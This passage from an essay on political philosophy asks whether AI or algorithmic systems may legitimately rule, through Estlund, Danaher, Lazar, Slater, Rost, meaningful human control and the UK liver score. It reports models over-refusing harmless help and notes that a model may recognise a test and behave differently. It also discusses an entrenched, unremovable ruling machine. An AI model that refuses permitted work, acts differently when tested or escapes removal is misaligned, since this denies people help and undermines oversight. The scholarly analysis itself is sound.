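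### What would make a machine the boss

Estlund's charge of an expert/boss fallacy applies to the four-step argument, which needs a principle connecting knowledge with a right to rule. He thinks the obvious candidate, that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws, is a bad one. Under that principle, he wrote on Cato Unbound, we could find out whether Catholics have a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholicism is correct. If Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide it.

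Most people never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Estlund proposes that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, including some mistaken ones. Racists who want to dominate others cannot defeat a justification by rejecting it. But an atheist can reasonably doubt that the pope knows God's will, so the pope could not justify ruling her on that ground even if he did know it.

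Estlund thinks that results matter. Choosing a country's laws by tossing a coin would be perfectly fair, but hardly anyone would feel bound by them. He compares democracy to a jury. If a jury acquits a guilty man, nobody may punish him privately, because a trial is a procedure that tends to reach the right verdict and that reasonable people can accept. He claims that democracy does better than chance and is the most accurate procedure that all reasonable people could accept.

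If the infallible machine's record became so plain that only an unreasonable person could doubt it, Estlund's objection would no longer apply. His own theory would then seem to favour the machine, because the machine would be more accurate than democracy and just as acceptable. He conjectures that no comparison between people who know better and people who know less could ever be generally acceptable. But he was thinking of comparisons between citizens, and a rule that everybody defers to the same machine does not rank any citizen above another.

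*Why Not Epistocracy?* by Estlund uses the example of a test to show why it is usually better for the wisest person to decide with others. The best student in a class will do worse alone than together with the next few best. But Estlund also reports Aristotle's concession that if someone were so wise that consulting others could only do harm, it would be ridiculous for the others to rule over that person. Estlund still does not think the challenge defeats democracy, though in a later paper he recommends taking seriously the possibility that it has no answer.

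Thomas Mulligan objects that Estlund's demand for general acceptability would rule out democracy too, along with every other plausible system. On the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the philosopher Jason Brennan accepts Estlund's point about experts, but he bases the case for epistocracy on something closer to a principle against authority, roughly that incompetent people have no right to exercise power over others. Voters in Birk's capital, for example, could flood somebody else's valley out of ignorance.

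Brennan's point is a strong argument against complacency about elections. It does not by itself give a machine the right to rule, since showing that one ruler lacks that right does not show that another has it. But somebody has to decide about the reservoir, and if nobody has a special right to do so, it seems sensible to choose the person or machine that would decide better.

Another objection applies even to an infallible machine. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of Estlund, observes that the available options might depend on the procedure a society uses. Suppose the best solution to Birk's water shortage is for every household to use a fifth less, and people would do this willingly if they had voted for it but would cheat if a machine ordered it. The machine would then correctly choose the best valley to flood, because it could not get people to save water voluntarily. The public,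 with more options, might choose less skilfully and still do better.

On Estlund's view, mistakes alone would not deprive the entrenched machine of authority, since juries and parliaments make mistakes and still bind people. But people can change the rules for juries and replace a parliament. The entrenched machine is more like the powerful Catholics, because once nobody can remove it, only its own assessment of whether it is still the best judge has any effect.

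### What a people can achieve

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by the wise, do not apply to rule by an AI that decides more correctly than any human or group. He still rejects AI rule because he thinks that a people, as distinct from the individuals in it, needs an adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement, and that no form of epistocracy, human or AI, provides one.

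His objection does not depend on the machine making mistakes, so it is one of the few that would still apply to an infallible machine. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 after decades of petitions, boycotts and arguments in parliament. If a machine had abolished it in 1750, the law would have come earlier, but without a campaign winning it or the public changing its mind.

In the same example, the people whom British ships carried across the Atlantic between 1750 and 1807 would surely have preferred the machine, and it would be grotesque to tell them that Britain needed the achievement. Collective achievement therefore cannot justify leaving a grave wrong in place when a machine could end it. It has more weight where the wrong is smaller, or where the people who would suffer from a mistake are the ones making the decision. In Birk that would include many decisions, such as how the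 country treats its old people or whether it pays more for water to save a valley.

An infallible machine could also leave people some problems to solve. But people might value an achievement less if they knew that the machine would have stepped in before anything went badly wrong. Parents step in like this for small children, and most adults would not want to live that way permanently. With the entrenched machine, people would have neither the achievement nor any guarantee of rescue.

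### Political questions without an answer to find

The argument so far assumes that there is a best decision for the machine to find. In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Innerarity argues that AI will never be able to take over strictly political questions. He thinks the limit has more to do with knowledge than with morality, and that better data and faster computers will not remove it, because people and machines decide in very different ways and people have the advantage in politics.

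In *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, an interview with the Catalan university UOC, he gives two reasons. The weaker is that machines lack the common sense to cope with incomplete information and need everything spelled out. This looks out of date. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar, describes a series of tests in which language models picked out the morally important features of written cases better than people, including philosophers, and were hardly distracted by irrelevant details.

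His other reason is better. He criticises what he calls a "democracy of recommendations", in which software would infer what people really want from their digital footprints, much as Amazon recommends products. He argues that what people want depends on what they say they want. A friend may correctly predict that a woman will accept a marriage proposal, but the prediction does not count as her acceptance. Likewise, even if software predicted exactly how Birk would vote on the reservoir, Birk would still not have voted.

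An infallible machine could know how much rain will fall and what each plan will cost. But if the right balance between cheap water and preserving an old valley partly depends on what people decide, there is no right answer for the machine to find until they decide. Estlund would probably disagree, since he thinks some political questions have correct answers. Both views could be right about different questions. Whether a law discriminates unjustly seems to have an answer before anyone votes, but whether to spend a surplus on a museum or a park may not.

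Innerarity also values democracy for correcting mistakes. Following Spinoza, he argues that people are unlikely to keep making the same mistake unanimously, and that opposition parties and free criticism make this even less likely. If people can remove a government, they have a way of finding out that it was wrong. This is a strong argument against a machine that makes mistakes and remains in power, though it would not apply to one that never made mistakes.

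Machines might help a public work out what it wants, even if its wishes are not simply there to be discovered. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, study tools that draw a collective view out of many individual opinions. In a poll, a sample of people choose between fixed answers, whereas on a platform such as Polis, participants write their own statements and rate each other's, and software searches for statements supported by people who otherwise disagree. Language models can now also be used to question people about their views and summarise thousands of free-form answers.

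The choices built into these tools affect the result. Suppose 900 people from Birk's capital and 100 from the valley rate two statements. 90% of the capital group and 10% of the valley group approve of "Flood the valley", which makes 820 people. 60% of each group approves of "Move the graveyard before any flooding", which makes 600. A simple count ranks flooding first, while a method that looks for agreement across groups ranks moving the graveyard first, and both count the responses correctly. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the collective will is indeterminate, meaning that some representations of it are better than others but no fact about it exists independently of every procedure.

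They therefore propose that people treat these summaries as compasses that suggest directions, never as binding decisions. They illustrate the opposite with Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a supercomputer interviews one voter and then decides who will run the country. Used as a compass, a summary might have shown people in the capital that they too cared about the graveyard, which no plan had mentioned, and they could have argued about it before parliament voted.

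Even a perfectly accurate tool would be fine as a compass, since the public would still have to choose where to go. The difficulty with a tool that is usually right is that its summaries can become binding in practice even if the law doesn't make them so, like the hospital plans that the health minister always signs. If parliament accepted the summary every year and nobody had another way of finding out what people thought, the tool would be entrenched without any law to protect it. Revel and Pénigaud name collective overreliance as the main danger. It would help to keep deciding some questions by ordinary debate and vote, without the tool, and to compare the results.

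### How anyone could check that a machine judges better

Where results are visible, a government could test fairly well whether a machine plans better than people do. It could randomly assign districts to the machine or to human planners, agree in advance on what to measure, and publish the results for ten years. This would show which planner achieves shorter waits or fewer deaths, but not how much preserving an old graveyard should count against a lower water bill.

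There is no comparable way to score moral judgement, and the problem is older than AI. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) argues that epistocracy cannot be put into practice because there is no way to identify politically competent people. Machines are easier to test than people in that researchers can put the same system through a thousand different cases, but harder in that a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

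Estlund's worry about hidden bias also applies to machines. Education might make people better judges, he says, but the educated might share some other trait, such as racism, that does more harm than their education does good. Researchers can correct for race, class and other traits they know about, but he thinks it hasty to assume that the list is complete. Gibbons, in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, argues that this reasoning extends well beyond epistocracy, and electorates have hidden biases too. But citizens with different biases can notice each other's, which is harder if a whole country relies on copies of one model.

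In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that the world could build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. One of the methods he suggests relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to write. Human philosophers could judge the reasoning of AI systems and select systems slightly better than themselves, which would then judge the next generation, and so on. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, doubted that this would work well enough, because people can check only the first generation and small losses add up. If each generation kept 95% of the previous one's reliability as a judge, less than half would remain after 14 generations.

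Another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to train several systems to reason in different ways, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then trust that system on moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about morality, which might also require the right starting intuitions.

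He places some hope in agreement. If systems built in very different ways reached the same moral conclusions, that would be evidence that they had found the truth, though weak evidence if they had all learned from much the same books and websites. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI safety, raises a question that comes before all these plans, which is whether people need to understand how philosophy finds answers at all before they can trust AI to find them.

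Because reasonable people disagree about deep moral questions, Lazar's group judges a model's response by whether it is well argued and falls within a socially acceptable range, rather than by whether it is correct. The models are impressive by that standard. When the group asked them to write the criteria for a good analysis of a moral dilemma, they matched or beat expert philosophers.

The models did less well when Lazar's team tested whether their judgements were consistent. The researchers wrote 100 series of seven statements, each statement clearly better than the one before, and had the models compare every statement with 30 others. A coherent judge should choose the later statements more and more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a model without the final stage of training scored 10%. In another study, many models refused to help people get round absurd or unjust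 rules, even where helping would have harmed nobody. The GPT models refused at almost the same high rate whatever the rule, while Claude and Gemini did noticeably better. An official who refused in this way would be a poor choice to govern Birk, however well she could analyse a dilemma. Lazar blames the way companies train the models and thinks they could fix it.

Researchers could also test whether a machine can overcome the prejudices of its own time, which is what Bentham's Bulldog mainly hopes for. They could train one only on texts from before 1750 and ask it whether slavery is wrong. A clear condemnation would be encouraging, though some writers had already condemned slavery by then and the machine might have learned this from them. It would also show only that the machine's answer matches the view most people hold today, and people today may be wrong about something else.

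Even a good test has to convince the people the machine would govern. The families in Birk's valley could reasonably ask who chose the measures, and whether the machine could have failed it. Comparing districts would address these questions better than a panel of philosophers could, because the families could look up the results each year, and the districts planned by people would still have planners who could take over if the machine fell behind.

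## Whether people may be ruled by decisions they cannot understand

Suppose the yearly results have convinced everyone in Birk, the imaginary country where software plans the reservoirs, that the software plans better than people do. Even the families whose valley it chose for a reservoir agree. But nobody can tell them why it chose their valley, and if they stay, the police will carry them out. They could reasonably ask what right the state has to remove them for reasons that nobody in the country can give.

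### Danaher's argument

Danaher thinks that public decisions of this kind lose legitimacy, which is what makes a use of power over people rightful. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. So reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

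He distinguishes this worry from a more familiar one about hidden systems, which threaten privacy by gathering and using people's data without their knowledge or consent. In 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store customers' data for up to two years, because it interfered too much with private life. Opaque systems threaten people's ability to follow the reasoning behind a decision. A government could publish a list of all the data it holds, get everyone's permission to use it, and still make decisions that nobody could understand.

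Danaher's example of opacity is an Amazon warehouse. People used to store similar things together in warehouses, so anyone who knew the scheme could find a book. Amazon's software gives each item a barcode and sends it to whichever shelf has room, so a novel might end up between a saucepan and a toy. This wastes less and moves stock faster. But no worker could remember where everything is, so the software also has to plot each worker's route. Danaher borrows the phrase "invisible barbed wire" from the technology critic Evgeny Morozov to describe how people can shut themselves in by adopting one useful system after another.

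The warehouse is a good example of dependence but a weak one of illegitimate power. Its workers know what the system is for, and they can see at once whether the saucepan is where the software said it would be. The families in Birk can't check their plan this way, and they have more at stake. Danaher himself says the warehouse is not completely opaque, but he fears that public decisions will come to depend on software in the same way, on a larger scale.

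He sets a fairly high standard of comprehension. If a tax office used software to choose whom to audit, he thinks taxpayers should be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though they need not know every detail. Knowing that the software looks for likely evaders would not be enough. It would not help much if the software's designers understood it, because the country would then be ruled by experts.

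### Four ways to keep people involved

Morozov wants people to politicise such systems and sabotage them. Danaher disagrees, partly because the devices that feed the systems data are everywhere and hard to notice, but mainly because the systems do a lot of good, such as helping understaffed tax offices catch evaders and electricity grids use more renewable energy. They might also be fairer than officials. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation protects minorities from officials' unconscious prejudice, and suggests that some people dislike it because they expect human officials to favour them. Danaher doesn't fully accept this, since programmers can build their own prejudices into software, but he thinks careful designers could reduce the bias. He therefore wants to keep the systems, and considers four other ways to keep people involved.

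One response is to require a person to review what the software decides, as European law has done since 1995 for some automated decisions. But that person cannot do this properly if nobody can interpret the decision. If only experts can interpret it, citizens and courts would have to rely on what the experts told them.

Another option is to improve people's minds with drugs or implants, which Danaher had suggested in an earlier paper. If everyone became as capable as the most capable people are today, experts would have less of an advantage. But people would still be unable to understand software that sorts billions of pieces of data.

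Some technologists want citizens to watch the authorities with wearable cameras and similar devices, which would give people evidence of how officials behave. Danaher objects that collecting evidence is different from understanding it, and even a perfect recording of an official reading out a decision would not show why the software made it.

Danaher's last option is for each person to team up with software of their own. When he was writing, teams of people and computers played the best chess. But the strongest human players could make poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too often, so such teams might mostly teach people to defer. Most people would also have to get their software from somebody else. If people instead merged their minds with the machines, there might no longer be separate individuals with a right to take part.

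Danaher thinks the best hope is to combine review with enhancement. The law would limit governments to systems that the most capable people could understand, and enhancement would help everyone else catch up. He doubts the enhancement technology will come in time.

Of his four options, software assistants have advanced the most since 2016. A resident of Birk can now ask a chatbot to explain a planning document that would once have taken her weeks to understand. But she would be relying on the chatbot instead of an expert, and it could not tell her why the software reached its decision if nobody had been able to work that out.

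### What voters and officials understand now

Danaher's first premise may set a standard that no government has ever met. Chomanski (2022) distinguishes a strong version of the premise from a weak one and finds the weak one more plausible. On the strong version, a decision is legitimate only if people can understand it and take part in it with adequate information. On the weak version, the lack of these things is only a reason to think the decision less legitimate, and a government would have to give good reasons for going ahead.

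Chomanski criticizes governments that say anyone who tried could understand their systems. He thinks that a government whose software can be followed only with expensive technical training is acting much like a city that must consult its residents before changing a law. The city holds a meeting that is open to everyone, but in a place residents can reach only by helicopter. Poor people can least afford the training, and they are often the people the software makes decisions about.

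Most voters have little reason to learn how such decisions are made. If a woman needs 100 hours to learn how the reservoir software works, and she has a 1 in 4,000 chance of casting the deciding vote, the right outcome would have to be worth 400,000 hours of her time, or about 45 years, to justify the effort. Chomanski cites a similar result from city planning. Some cities offered residents mapping software to help them take part, but participation did not rise.

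Officials may not understand their own decisions very well either. Chomanski imagines a Queen Oona who tries criminal cases and whose verdicts vary with her hunger and her polo team's results. Her verdicts become more accurate when she takes advice from a sage who never explains herself, and more accurate still when she always defers to the sage. He thinks we should welcome each change. We would lose Oona's explanations, but he argues they were worth less than they seemed. In one study he cites, judges setting bail said they weighed many things, including the defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. He concludes that real voters may have "little to lose" from algocracy.

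This is a good argument against requiring every voter to understand every decision, but a less convincing reason to think that nothing is lost when nobody understands them. Two hundred families can hire a £20,000 engineer for £100 each, and if she finds a mistake, everyone in the country can read about it in a newspaper. In Aster, the imaginary country whose parliament changed its mind about a reservoir, most people never looked at a rainfall table, but they benefited because somebody did.

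A judge's stated reasons are useful even when they are not her real ones. If she says she refused bail because the defendant had no family nearby, his lawyer can bring his mother to court. An appeal judge can ask whether the stated reason would justify the decision, without knowing whether hunger influenced the first judge. Oona's sage gives no reasons that a lawyer could challenge.

### Who owes the explanation

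In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads rulers to breach their obligations to the public and violate the public's rights. Software doesn't seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense, so standards meant for human rulers don't apply to it with the same force. Volkov concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need new grounds for objecting, not that such rule is legitimate.

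For example, a minister who won't say why she closed a ward may be doing a friend a favour, and she breaks her duty to answer to parliament. Software has no friends to favour and no such duty. Perhaps its decision is more like a landslide, which could have destroyed the families' homes in the valley without anyone wronging them.

But people choose to buy the software, and people act on its decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, apply the demands of legitimacy to anyone who can make decisions about the design, deployment or use of an automated system, if those decisions substantially affect other people's interests. In Birk, that would include the minister who approved the system, the company that chose its aims and the officials who order the evictions. Even a machine that nobody could switch off would need police officers to carry people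 out of their homes. Volkov's argument would be hard to answer if machines did the enforcing too, though the families could then blame whoever had let that happen.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's lives when they cannot do the same to you. He argues that power must be used for good ends, by the right people, and according to proper rules. He adds a publicity requirement, which is that the people who authorise the use of power must be able to find out whether it meets these conditions.

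Suppose a town deputises 1,000 residents to enforce its litter laws. A computer picks them at random and tells each one privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger says she has been deputised and orders you to pick up a can you didn't drop. She is telling the truth, but neither you nor anyone else can confirm it. Lazar thinks the town has tried and failed to give her authority.

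Lazar's requirement is easier to meet than Danaher's in one way, because Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community and only partly to the person a decision affects. They don't have to explain every decision, but they must be able to explain their system to a reasonably competent citizen who asks. If secrecy is essential, as with some military systems, they can explain it in private to the public's representatives.

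In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent out thousands of demands for the repayment of benefits, based on averaging people's incomes over time. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. After averaging, she appeared to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. Lazar observes that an explanation of the system's decisions revealed a rule that it should not have been applying. People could see this without reading its code.

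A common objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since a sensible patient takes the medicine that works best even if nobody knows why it works. Lazar replies that the patient's choice is reasonable because researchers have tested the medicine in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and the doctors want the patients to get well. Governments that use opaque software often can't meet all of these conditions. In Birk, the comparison of districts provides the tests, but the families' interests conflict with those of the city that needs the water, so the families have more reason than a patient to ask for an explanation.

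Lazar also thinks that people are less self-governing if they do well without knowing why. His example is someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to live a successful life. This seems right, but it is a weaker complaint than the first, because most people would accept a little less self-government for clean water.

### Justifying the system

Lazar's tests concern procedure, and a bad system could pass them. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* (2025) gives the example of the algorithm that set British school-leavers' A-level grades after the pandemic forced the government to cancel the exams. It used each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools did worst. Yet the education secretary had authorised the algorithm, it followed fixed rules, and it did not discriminate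 on any legally prohibited ground. The public thought it unfair because it favoured private schools.

Pamuk wants officials to justify whole systems in public. They should explain why they chose a system's aim, how they trained the system, how well it meets that aim, and how it affects different groups of people. They should defend these choices by standards that people settle through politics rather than derive from existing law. In the A-level case, the government explained its choices, such as keeping grades in line with those of earlier years, so people could connect those choices to the results. They protested, and two senior officials resigned.

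Pamuk thinks explaining decisions to individuals can make matters worse. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support of terrorist groups. Within about six weeks, people had reported 1,400 revoked visas. If the department had told each student which phrases led it to revoke her visa, other students would have learned what not to write, and the government would have gained more control over what they said. Pamuk would rather know how officials defined a terrorist, whose posts they used for training, and how many innocent students they would expel to catch one sympathiser.

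Publishing a system's technical details isn't enough to let the public judge it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to estimate which children are at risk of harm at home, and it has been unusually open about its data and methods. Researchers who have studied the system still disagree about whether it is biased against black or poor families. Pamuk argues that the county never justified its choices in a public forum where the families most affected could respond, so its openness led to a dispute among experts that the public could not settle.

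Her proposal is practical for opaque systems because people can count who wins and who loses without looking inside the software. It works best for allocation, where a system decides thousands of similar cases. Birk will build only one reservoir, so there will be no pattern to examine. Officials there would have to say what they had told the software to value and what each of the other valleys would have cost. Even a justified system can be wrong about one person, such as an applicant who missed a deadline because they were in hospital. That applicant needs someone who will listen to their case, however fair the system is on average.

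### Authorising what nobody can explain

Good aims and good results do not give anyone the right to run a system, just as expertise does not make someone the boss. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a brilliant investor, who would still need a friend's permission to manage the friend's money.

A country might consent to being ruled by an AI. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) imagines an AI called Landru that drafts laws better than politicians do and tracks what the public wants. Politicians get used to adopting its proposals. When one of them finally rejects a proposal, the consequences are bad, and the angry public votes in a referendum to always defer to Landru.

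Slater thinks that this society has lost something even if every law is good. Similarly, an employer whose assistant buys new office furniture without asking can complain that the decision was hers, even if she would have ordered the same desks. Slater argues that a people governs itself only if it authorises important decisions, and that it can't authorise what it knows nothing about. He thinks a single referendum that transfers power permanently is not enough, because self-government has to last. He doesn't say how often people must vote.

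He would let Landru propose laws as long as people could see why it chose them over the alternatives and could vote on the proposals. Not everyone would have to understand the explanation, because those who did could explain it to the others. Ireland did something similar when a citizens' assembly helped set the question for its abortion referendum.

People often agree to things they don't fully understand, which may seem to be a problem for Slater. A patient can consent to an anaesthetic without knowing how it works, but she knows what it is for, what the main risks are and what will happen if she refuses. This suggests that consent depends on that kind of information. If Birk held a referendum that asked only whether to approve the software's plan, voters would be authorising very little. The ballot paper could instead list three valleys, with the cost of each, the number of families who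 would have to move and the risk of a water shortage. Voters could then choose between the valleys even if nobody could follow how the risks were calculated, provided that somebody could check whether such figures had been accurate before.

### When the ruler is much cleverer than the ruled

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether existing theories of government could justify the authority of a superintelligent machine with limited legal powers. He argues that they all assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have minds of roughly the same kind and power. John Rawls holds that citizens must be able to assess the reasons that rulers give. Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if they can contest the decisions of those in power. Joseph Raz requires less, since people can accept an authority's directives without following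 its reasoning, but Rost points out that they still need to judge whether it has served them well.

Rost thinks opacity defeats these theories only when the reasoning is too complex for any human mind, since better research or tougher laws might cure the other kinds. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, as long as the court warned them about its limits. The company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, but it was a simple statistical model that people could have understood.

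Rost thinks a large enough gap would also make separate safeguards fail together. Legislators may not follow everything a central bank does, but they can look at inflation, question the governor and appoint a new one. If three safeguards each miss one bad decision in five, and their failures are independent, all three will miss the same bad decision only once in 125 times. But if all three rely on the same human ability to judge the machine, and its mistakes are beyond that ability, they could all miss the same one in five.

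Rost's framework might seem to guarantee his conclusion, since he takes its standards from democratic theory and applies them to a machine he has defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results under it. Central banks do fairly well on accountability, while emergency powers look fragile. This is only a partial answer, because people run all those institutions. The results show that the framework can tell better human institutions from worse ones, but not that any machine could satisfy it. Rost says a more permissive theory would need a basis for legitimacy other than reasons that citizens can assess, protection against domination that does not depend on their ability to contest decisions, and proof that institutions can stop the safeguards from failing together.

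He argues that a brilliant machine's advantage comes from thinking in ways that people cannot, but he may also overstate how much it would lose by keeping to decisions that people can assess. People can sometimes check an answer that they could not have found, as with the short proof that no other budget would save more lives. No such proof could show that the water was worth the loss of an old valley, so people would have to decide that themselves or take the machine's word.

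### What people can still demand

Chomanski's evidence rules out requiring every citizen to understand every decision, and anaesthetics and budget proofs show that people can reasonably accept a result without following the process behind it. A more modest requirement still holds. A government may force people to obey a decision if people outside the government can find out what the system aims at, who chose that aim, what evidence it uses, whom it harms and which alternatives it rejected, and can use what they learn to get the decision changed.

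Like Lazar and Chomanski, we should treat this as a matter of degree. In an epidemic, a government might be right to follow an unexplained system for a few weeks if it was clearly saving lives. The demand for reasons matters more when nobody can reverse a decision or measure its results, or when the costs fall on a few people who are easily outvoted. Flooding the valley is irreversible, and its costs fall on the families.

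By this standard, the health ministry broke no law but lost its legitimacy once nobody was left who could give the member of parliament a reason that could be challenged.

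## What meaningful human control over collective decisions requires

To win back legitimacy, the health ministry could hire someone who knows why each ward is closing and can explain it to the member of parliament. That would help, but the ward might still close regardless of the member's reply, so control must require more than explanation. Campaigners, lawyers and philosophers worried about weapons that choose their own targets have worked longest on what else it requires. Article 36, a British campaign group, called for "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force. Many governments accepted the principle before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant.

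### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply the missing theory of meaningful human control. One of their examples is a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. He is in the loop, since nothing happens without him, but he lacks the information and options he would need to control anything.

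Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow an account of responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this account, a person is responsible for an action if her way of deciding responds to reasons and is her own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that someone across the street needs rescuing and still be unable to go out, so his way of deciding doesn't respond to reasons. A victim of brainwashing may act on reasons, but her way of deciding isn't her own. They treat a machine as part of the way people decide, and turn these two requirements into conditions for controlling it.

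The tracking condition is that the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. It must give the right answer, and it must be able to give a different one if the facts are different. In one experiment, software seemed to have learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

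The tracing condition requires that people be able to trace an outcome to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and is accountable for it. That person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. An airline pilot relies on a collision-avoidance system in emergencies that leave no time to think, so his duty is to check beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If its designers made that check impossible, they are responsible.

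Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present these conditions as necessary, and they accept that a system could meet them and still pursue bad goals. For example, a weapon that reliably followed a cruel general's reasons would be under his control.

### From weapons to public budgets

Tracking is fairly easy to test on a planning system, even if nobody understands how the system works. Officials can change the facts or rules it is given and see whether the plan changes. They can ask whether the ward would stay open if births in the town doubled, or which wards the system would reopen if parliament ruled that no woman in labour should have to travel for more than an hour. A system that closed the ward in every case would be responding to something else, perhaps the age of the building. But someone has to think of the questions, and a ministry without planners might never ask about the road that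 floods every winter.

A harder problem is whose reasons the system should track. A weapon usually serves a chain of command with one commander at the top, while a budget serves millions of people who want different things from it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave this question open, requiring only that the reasons be human and relevant. A system that tracked the finance minister's wish to spend less might meet their condition while ignoring everyone who lives near the ward.

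Tracing also works differently for a budget than for a weapon. The minister who signs the hospital plans does not understand them, so responsibility probably runs back, as it does for the drunk driver, to the officials who stopped paying for a parallel plan. But those officials have retired, and blaming them will not keep the ward open. For a weapon, it may be enough that a court can find the person responsible afterwards, but a budget needs a responsible person who is still in office and has the power to change the plan.

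Even that may not give the public control. Suppose Birk, the imaginary country with the reservoir, had an infallible machine that took proper account of everybody's reasons, and engineers who understood it and answered for it. This arrangement would meet both conditions, yet the people of Birk could not change the machine's aims. The two conditions come from a theory of responsibility, so they are more useful for working out who is to blame than who is in charge. Control over collective decisions also requires that the public can choose the aims and change them later.

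### Choosing ends and choosing means

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed a way to give the public that choice in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Citizens choose society's ends, including how much of one they would give up for another, and politicians, officials and experts find the means. Nobody is an expert on what a whole society should want, so every citizen has an equal claim to choose. Few citizens have time to learn hydrology or health economics, but they don't need to if the experts pursue the ends citizens chose.

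In Christiano's division of labor, a planning system could take the experts' place. Citizens would tell it what they wanted, and it would work out how to achieve it. Since officials could test whether the system served those goals, the division would also settle whose reasons count.

The difficulty is that people often find out what they want only when they see what it costs. In the earlier example of a district with £4 million and 60 staff, a clinic saves two lives a year and an ambulance station saves three. If the district's residents simply asked the system to save as many lives as possible, it would build two clinics and two stations and save ten lives. But there are other plans within the budget:

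| Clinics | Ambulance stations | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 |

Each extra clinic leads to one more death a year. Some residents might decide that a third clinic, with a midwife people know and a place to take a feverish child at night, is worth the additional death. Others would be appalled. Hardly anyone could have given the number of deaths before somebody did the calculation, so the residents could not have decided on their goals first and then left the system to work out how to achieve them.

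Christiano's division can still work if citizens can state an aim, see several plans, and then change the aim or ask for other plans. But this gives whoever draws up the table a lot of power over the choice. If the system had shown only the first row, the residents would have approved it without knowing they had made a choice. They need to be able to ask for a missing row and have someone other than the system check its numbers.

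### The score that ranks patients for donor livers

The formula used to rank patients for donor livers in the United Kingdom contains a choice about what transplants should achieve. For most of the livers they received, transplant centres used to choose among their own patients. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, introduced a national ranking for many of the adults on the waiting list. For each liver, a statistical model uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to estimate how long each patient would live over the next five years with and without the transplant. The difference between the two estimates is the Transplant Benefit Score, and the liver is offered first to the patient with the highest score.

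The five-year limit matters a great deal, even though the aim of giving each liver to the person who would gain most from it sounds hard to dispute. Most people who receive a liver live at least five years, so the score depends largely on how soon a patient would die without one. The invented figures below, in years, show the effect the limit can have.

| | With the liver | Without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
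| Woman of 30, next 5 years | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Man of 63, next 5 years | 4.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Woman of 30, next 25 years | 19.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 |
| Man of 63, next 25 years | 11.0 | 1.5 | 9.5 |

When an old man and a young woman both need a liver, the man may get it if the allocation model counts only the next five years of survival, and the woman may get it if the model counts 25. There are decent reasons for a short limit, since predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go, and counting every future year would push older people towards the back of the queue. Statisticians can estimate how unreliable the long predictions are, but their expertise doesn't tell them how much an old man's three years should count against a young woman's fifteen.

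An individual patient cannot easily object to her rank, because it depends on the scores of strangers and her own doctors no longer choose between her and their other patients. Other doctors and researchers could object more easily, because NHS Blood and Transplant publishes the formula and anyone can enter an imaginary patient and see the result. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia and colleagues reported that some of the results were implausible, particularly for people with cancer. They later found that the score was likely to disadvantage younger patients. The *Financial Times* brought the dispute to a wider public in November 2023.

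NHS Blood and Transplant defended the scheme by pointing to a fall in deaths on the waiting list, which is a strong defence. The scheme also does well on the two conditions, because it tracks the reason its designers gave it and people can trace it to a public body with an advisory group of specialists. Better statistics might fix the implausible predictions for cancer. The disadvantage to the young is a fault only if five years is the wrong limit, and Christiano would leave that sort of question to citizens. But citizens could not have answered it sensibly before seeing who would gain and who would lose, and by then the scheme was already running.

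### Robodebt

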